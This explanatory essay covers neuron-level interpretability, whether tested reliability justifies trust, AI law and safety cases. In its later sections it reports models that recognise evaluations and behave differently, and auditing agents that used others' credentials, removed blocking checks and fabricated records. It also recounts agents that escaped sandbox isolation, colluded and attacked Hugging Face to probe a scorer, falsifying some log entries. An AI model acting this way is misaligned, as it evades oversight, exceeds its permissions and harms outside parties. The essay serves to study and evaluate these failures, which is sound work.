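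His strongest evidence comes from new versions of InceptionV1. In the last layer of the original, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. In versions with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones represented broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect the small ones to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

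The evidence from language models is less developed. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range as separate "poles", so a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two poles with one job each. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it and on what he counts as one thing. For example, the strong activations of a "Titanic" neuron concern the ship, while its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines.

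### The dispute over what counts as one meaning

An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure can't be compared directly with the later 90 per cent. The earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons, and the two projects assessed neurons differently.

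The Hindustan Times article gives a fairer comparison. When Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, he estimated that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way. The model had not changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

Nanda suspects that the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because a person with enough imagination can find something in common between almost any two things. The essay describes one neuron as tracking the satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase works better than an expensive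 one. The more detail such descriptions are allowed, the easier it is to find one that fits, just as a learner with enough functions to choose from can fit random labels. To guard against this, a description has to predict the neuron's activity on text that was not used to write it.

Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, knowing what each one detects wouldn't be enough to reveal what they do together. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The same problem arises in the modular-addition network, where a neuron that responds to a wave of speed 14 is easy to describe, but the description doesn't show that the network adds.

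The claim has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked to Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Later tests on language models

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper published by Goodfire on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For every input, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those selectively used parts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which they call modest. For comparison, under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, training a model of Chinchilla's size with 100 times the computation lowers its loss by less than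 7 per cent. The two models differ, but a 2.9 per cent rise is probably not negligible.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If tornadoes make up 1 per cent of its activity, a description that mentions only Colorado loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy on the passages where the neuron is active.

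A harder test used the descriptions to simulate how strongly a neuron responds to each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, substituted the simulated values, and reversed 73 per cent of the damage that they considered recoverable. This result held only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, a weaker position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

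In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, then examined what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Earlier work had mostly recorded what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is, to the activity that passes between layers. The paper describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

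They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as one would expect if facts are spread out, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An observer could therefore read the individual neurons, even though the model did not store the fact in any single place.

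Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested the neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Several methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

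Their study of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, is also relevant to generalisation. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. This agrees with the evidence that emergent misalignment draws on internal patterns that existed before fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why training selects some neurons and not others.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

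Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding concepts that a model could express in words, even if it doesn't. Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens calculates how a small change in activity at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, and averages the result over many positions in many texts. Suppose the activity is just two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the score for "Paris", and raising the second by 1 subtracts 1. Activity of (2, 1) then gives "Paris" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The lens scores every word in the vocabulary this way and lists the highest. Averaging picks out the words a pattern of activity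 usually makes the model likely to produce, not just the next word in one sentence.

The researchers also tested the lens by changing the model's internal representations. In one experiment, they replaced its representation of Spanish with that of French. The model still continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish, but when asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it gave a different answer. The representation therefore affected an answer that required the model to use the concept, but not its routine writing of Spanish. The lens apparently misses much of a model's processing.

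Some positions are so noisy that they distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens, J++, which sorts the activity at each layer into groups, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. J++ found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the older lens. Since Shone and Dunlap used the older lens to decide which concepts a neuron contributes, some of that lens's noise may affect their 1 per cent figure.

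The paper's title borrows the term "global workspace" from research on consciousness, and this drew most of the criticism. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that everything in the paper depends on the J-lens and that the method could not disprove the theory of consciousness. Experiments like the one with Spanish can test the separate question of whether the lens reads concepts correctly.

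### Measurements that would decide

Superposition and recursive generalisation lead to different predictions about retraining. If unrelated concepts share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, training the same network from new random weights should produce different combinations each time. If concepts share a neuron because they are related, similar combinations should return. Researchers could test this on small language models, which take little compute to train.

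To test whether the standard for saying a neuron has one meaning is too loose, they could mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same agents for a single description. If the agents often find a convincing description that passes the same tests as descriptions of real neurons, the 90 per cent figure means very little. They could also look for later neurons that read combinations of unrelated earlier neurons, as superposition requires. Finding many such circuits would be strong evidence against Cammarata's view.

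A test of completeness would simultaneously replace every neuron in a model with a simulation based on its description. A recovery of 73 per cent for one neuron is little guide to how well this would work, because small errors in each layer can add up. Researchers could then use the simulated model's loss to compare neurons with autoencoder features, provided that both sets of descriptions have the same total length.

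Checking Nanda's worry about combinations requires a test of behaviour. One team would train hidden behaviours into some models and leave others alone, and auditors would predict what each model will do on prompts that nobody has tried. Some auditors would have neuron descriptions, some a sparse autoencoder or the J-lens, and some only the model's answers. The models without a hidden behaviour would be the most informative, because an auditor can find one bad behaviour with a partial explanation but needs a nearly complete explanation to say with confidence that there is none.

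## Is tested reliability enough for trust, or is understanding needed?

Nobody yet understands a large transformer well enough to rule out hidden faults, but people rely on such models every day because they have usually worked. Some philosophers think a good record can justify this reliance by itself. Critics reply that a record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and that people who don't know how a system works can't tell when a change in those conditions will matter.

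### The case for reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can have good reason to believe the results of a large computer simulation even though, as Humphreys pointed out, nobody can check every step of it. On their view, computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

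Scientists do need evidence that the simulation is reliable, and this can come from four sources. The first is checking that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and that the results match measurements (validation). The second is agreement between differently built models, the third is how well similar techniques have worked before, and the fourth is expert judgement. As an example of the second, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although their estimates of its size differed by 5 to 10 per cent. However, both used the same starting conditions, so a mistake there could have made both results wrong.

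Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to show that the sources are themselves reliable. Durán and Formanek do require it, which fits scientific practice better, but they admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning, where part of the first source is much weaker. A weather simulation starts from physical equations, so engineers can check the program against them. They can check that a digit network's code multiplies correctly, but they have no equations for what makes a 7 to compare with its weights. More therefore depends on validation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports that Durán also counts acceptance by different communities as a sign of reliability. That seems weak evidence unless those communities have tested the system themselves.

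Validation can be very strong. AlphaFold 2, a deep learning model that predicts the shapes of proteins, performed extremely well in a 2020 competition, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of its more than 200 million predictions are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

Doctors relied on treatments they could not explain long before deep learning. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Relying on plausible explanations, on the other hand, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that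 this theory was false. If we accept a drug because it did well in trials, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate diagnostic network only because nobody can explain it, and rejecting it would lead to missed diagnoses.

The comparison with drugs has limits. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, but a company may replace its AI model every few months. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, whereas many tests of diagnostic networks measure only accuracy on stored images.

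### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be zero, but if it were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

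| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million | about 10 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a limit of one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

The calculation uses no information about how the system works, so it applies to both an espresso machine and a transformer. This makes it useful for opaque systems, but it depends on several assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 trials are really 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the system always passes or fails all rewordings of a scenario together, there are only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3 per cent.

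The reviewers scoring the trials must also notice every failure. If they miss half of them, a clean record of 10,000 trials only supports an upper limit of about 6 failures in 10,000. Missed failures are a serious problem when a model writes long programs or gives advice on subjects the reviewers know less well.

Another assumption is that the trials are a random sample from the conditions of use. Suppose a network for reading chest X-rays makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, ten of which come from a new type of scanner. Ten successes only limit its failure rate on that scanner to about 26 per cent. If the hospital then uses the new scanner for a fifth of its patients, the overall failure rate could be about 5 per cent, over 170 times the limit calculated from all 10,000 images. If the test included no images from the new scanner, it would give no limit for it.

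Conversations with language models create a similar gap. In a November 2026 paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argues that tests with a single prompt may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply after a user gradually changes the context. Even a million single-prompt tests would provide little evidence of how a model behaves twenty messages into a conversation.

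### When will past success stop?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help to predict disease. Even a million more test images from the same hospital wouldn't reveal that the network relied on the word, because they would contain the same clue. Once people know this, they can predict that the network's accuracy will fall if the hospital changes its machines or labels.

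Tests can reveal when past success will stop, although some critics of reliabilism conclude that only knowledge of a mechanism can. A test at a second hospital could expose the problem, and regular checks on new patients would show a fall in accuracy. But someone has to think of testing at the second hospital, and regular checks find the fall only after it has affected patients. Someone who knows the mechanism may be able to predict the fall before then.

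Understanding a network's mechanism may not be enough without knowledge of the world outside it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed models that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, many more would have died and the prediction would have become false.

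Both sides can use this case. A readable model lets doctors see the surprising rule about asthma and question it. Defenders of reliability reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. They are right that a readable rule can mislead, since someone might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. But doctors who saw only the model's overall accuracy would have less reason to ask whether it was suitable for deciding whom to send home.

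### Models that people can read

Rudin's solution is to use models that people can understand directly. She argues that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses over 130 pieces of information. In data from a Florida county, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

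- male and between 18 and 20,
- between 21 and 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

Simple models also leave less room for mistakes in the data. If each of the 130 entries on a form has a 1 per cent chance of containing a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will have at least one. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge could see that omission at once in a readable model, but may not know about it in a secret one.

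Understanding can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was collected, and correcting these led to much larger improvements.

Many companies keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that if the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, a person looking at one case doesn't know whether it is among the 10 per cent where they disagree. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that they use the same information. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended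 on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin's argument is strong for predictions from a short table of facts. But COMPAS is not a deep network. Experts designed it by hand, and she says it would be interpretable if the company published it, so the case is mainly an argument against secrecy. She acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image classifiers without losing accuracy. Nobody has found a short set of rules that can translate a novel or repair a large program. For such tasks, the choice is usually between an opaque model and a much less capable one.

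### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Some philosophers of medicine argue that a less accurate but readable model could still lead to better decisions if doctors could recognise its mistakes and overrule it. This argument depends on how people use explanations, which researchers have tested directly.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction from two or eight features of the apartment, while others saw only the prediction. Seeing a calculation with two features made people better at anticipating the model's predictions. But people who saw how the model worked were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, possibly because the extra information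 distracted them from the apartment.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how well 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Each then saw an ordinary AI model's predictions for some patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. The biased model might, for example, favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the predictions.

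| Help given to the clinician | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and even that gain could easily have been due to chance. Explanations may therefore not protect doctors from a faulty model.

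Rudin's criticism of heat maps helps to explain this result. A heat map shows where in the image a network found relevant information but not how it used that information. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a single photograph of a dog. But her criticism doesn't explain the apartment experiment, where people saw the actual calculation of a simple model, the kind she recommends.

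Neither experiment tested specialists who had days to examine a model before its release. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, which suggests that such specialists may benefit more. A busy doctor has to judge one prediction at a time, while an auditor who finds that a network relies on the word "portable" can get the developers to fix the problem for every patient.

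### Models that recognise tests

The calculation of the upper limit also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. More tests of the same kind would have strengthened the misleading evidence that the cars were clean. Language models can also often distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

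Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

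These scores are hard to compare between studies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here but 0.83 in an earlier study, from 2025, that used different transcripts and questions, as The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports. In the earlier study, it scored 0.95 on multi-step tasks that involve tools. Both studies asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so they measured the ability to recognise a test, not how often models consider the question unprompted.

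Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count how often this reasoning mentions that the model might be in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such mentions rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model recognises tests more often.

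A model can recognise a test without saying so, so a low rate of mentioning tests is not reassuring by itself. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

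In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar gap in six open models. They obtained a direction in each model's internal activity by comparing prompts that said "You are talking to a real user" with prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. Activity along this direction distinguished real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7 in at least one layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The rank correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19, though a strong correlation was unlikely when so few answers mentioned a test. When the researchers pushed activity in four of the models towards the "test" end, those models generally mentioned being tested more often, so the signal can affect what they write.

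Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

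The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the difference. They respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of runs when they guessed the purpose correctly. When they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, the rate was 22.8 per cent, presumably because they took the warning for such an instruction. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, the result shows that a test can make a model look less safe than it is in use, as well as safer.

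A clean test record can be almost worthless if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 2,000 tests provide evidence, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit on the failure rate. Researchers don't usually know how many tests a model recognises. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

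Access to a model's internal activity can help researchers interpret its test results. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. However, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed one internal signal that distinguished tests from conversations. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The ordinary test results therefore probably depended partly on the model recognising the tests, although suppressing a signal can also disturb a model in other ways. The experiment required access to the network's internal activity, though not a full explanation of the network.

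### What each kind of understanding could add

A general guarantee already connects tests in one set of conditions, $P$, with use in another, $Q$. For a fixed model with error rates $L_P$ and $L_Q$,

$$L_Q \;\le\; L_P + \max_A\,|Q(A) - P(A)|$$

where the last term is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event $A$. In the earlier example, the new scanner's share of images rose from 0.1 to 20 per cent. If nothing else changed, the last term is 0.199, so the guarantee allows an error rate of about 20 per cent. It has to assume that the network might fail on every additional image from the new scanner, because it contains no information about which differences matter to the network.

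A theory of generalisation might show how far test results extend to untested conditions. The argument for convolutional networks does this in one narrow case. If a classifier's answers don't depend on position, its test results for objects in the middle of an image also apply to objects near the side. No accepted theory establishes how far test results extend to a new scanner or a much longer conversation. Such a theory would be especially useful for fine-tuned language models, because training on one narrow task can change their behaviour on unrelated ones, as emergent misalignment has shown.

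Examining a network's internal workings could help find rare failures that testing would probably miss. Suppose a model behaves well unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the phrase appears in one prompt in a billion. Three million random tests would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. A theory that predicted average performance wouldn't help either, because such rare failures hardly affect the average. Someone who could interpret the relevant part of the network might find the phrase before it appeared in a prompt, although current tools cannot guarantee this.

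Auditors can also search for failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that were blocking them and fabricated records. Developers can try to fix the failures found this way. But because the agents chose difficult situations, their results don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures to find.

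How much understanding people need before trusting a model depends on how much harm its failures could cause. A post office can test a digit reader on its own mail, and a misread postcode usually only delays a letter. For an AI agent that could shut down a power grid, even one failure in a billion actions might be too many. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below that would take 3 billion realistic trials without a failure. At a million trials a day, the test would last over eight years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model well before it ended.

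## What laws and safety practice require when a model cannot be explained

European and Californian law both allow companies to sell an AI model even if nobody can explain how its parameters produce its output. Companies must document and test the model, and in some cases people must be able to overrule it or get reasons for a decision.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess who gets a loan. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. They must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", which seems to allow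 systems that have no such features. Article 13 therefore requires documentation and usable information, but not an account of the system's internal workings.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A radiologist could meet the requirement for understanding by knowing that a network is unreliable on images from portable machines, without knowing which neurons respond to them. But it is much easier to give people the power to overrule a system than the ability to notice when they should. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians could ignore the biased model, but their accuracy still fell by about 11 percentage points.

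Article 86 lets a person who is seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet much of this duty by experiment. Suppose its network refuses a loan to someone who earns 2,000 euros a month, but approves it when the bank changes only the income to 2,400. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant this without knowing how the network combines income with everything else. The same change in income might not lead to approval for another applicant.

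In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right in data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that it might help to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A complete list of a network's weights would presumably also fail as a legal explanation, because no customer could follow it.

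Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to document how they designed, trained and tested a model. Under an annex, they must also state what the model is designed to optimise and, "as applicable", the relevance of its different parameters. The requirement about parameters is the closest these rules come to requiring an account of the model's internal workings, but it can hardly mean an explanation of each parameter, because nobody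 could provide that for a model with billions of them. Article 55 adds testing and risk-management duties for providers of the most capable models, who must evaluate them, try to provoke bad behaviour, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but the Act does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year. That audit would mainly have checked whether developers were meeting their obligations, which an auditor can do without explaining a model.

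Both laws focus mainly on models that companies release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to comply with them, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, the kind of risk involved in the most serious incident of 2026.

### An argument that a system is safe enough

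A safety case is meant to supply a judgement that a system is safe, which documents and test results do not provide by themselves. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

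For example, suppose a company wants an AI agent to repair its internal software. It expects to run a million tasks a year and will accept about one serious unauthorised action in that time, such as deleting customer records. Its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts serious harm in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | No attempts in 30,000 test tasks | The agent behaves in real tasks as it does in tests |
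| A monitor misses about 1 attempt in 100 | It stopped 990 of 1,000 planted attempts | Real attempts are as easy to recognise as planted ones |
| About 1 task in a million leads to serious harm | The two figures multiplied | The agent is no more likely to try what the monitor would miss |
| Harm stays inside the company | Testers failed to get out of the agent's sandbox (its isolated environment) in a month | The agent will not find a way out that the testers missed |

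The figures give about one harmful action a year, as the company wanted, but the evidence column would look the same if the true number were much higher. If the monitor misses half of all attempts instead of one in a hundred, the number rises to 50. If the agent also attempts harm ten times as often in real tasks as the tests suggested, it rises to 500.

The first two assumptions concern how the agent and the monitor generalise, so a theory of generalisation might support them. It probably wouldn't help much with the third, which depends on whether the agent can work out what the monitor checks for. Examining the agent's network to find out whether it represents the monitor at all would be more useful there.

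Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses evidence from inside the model to check the assumption that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real use. The model behaved moderately worse when researchers suppressed its internal signal for tests, so the reassuring behavioural results were a weaker guide to real use than they had seemed. More behavioural tests of the same kind could not have shown this. But the experiment did not provide a better way to predict real use from tests, because nobody knows how closely a model with one signal suppressed resembles a model that does not suspect it is being tested.

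### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program while working in an environment meant to isolate the agent from the internet and other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents still exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

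Investigators learned a good deal about the circumstances. Many tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join in. Impossible tasks and persistence evidently made the behaviour much more likely, but they don't explain why the agents attacked another company when they could have given up.

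The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, and they had found a general way to produce the expected answers, but they thought the scorer might also check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

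METR's account seems better supported, since it explains why agents kept going when they already had answers. It is based on the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote while working. In this reasoning, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Such records are much more informative than a list of actions, but they show only what the agents expressed. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether the same considerations drove its choices. METR could not even question the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

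It is less clear why training produced agents like these. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. It had also trained models to work together through an approved tool, and believes they generalised from this to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was absent. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

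This explanation is plausible, and the effect resembles emergent misalignment, but a rise during training does not identify its cause. Researchers would have to repeat part of the training twice, once without the cooperation tool and once without the rewarded cheating, and see which change removed the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded from its investigation how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

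Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR found no case in which the assistants lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, though these falsifications all appeared to be small experiments.

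### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

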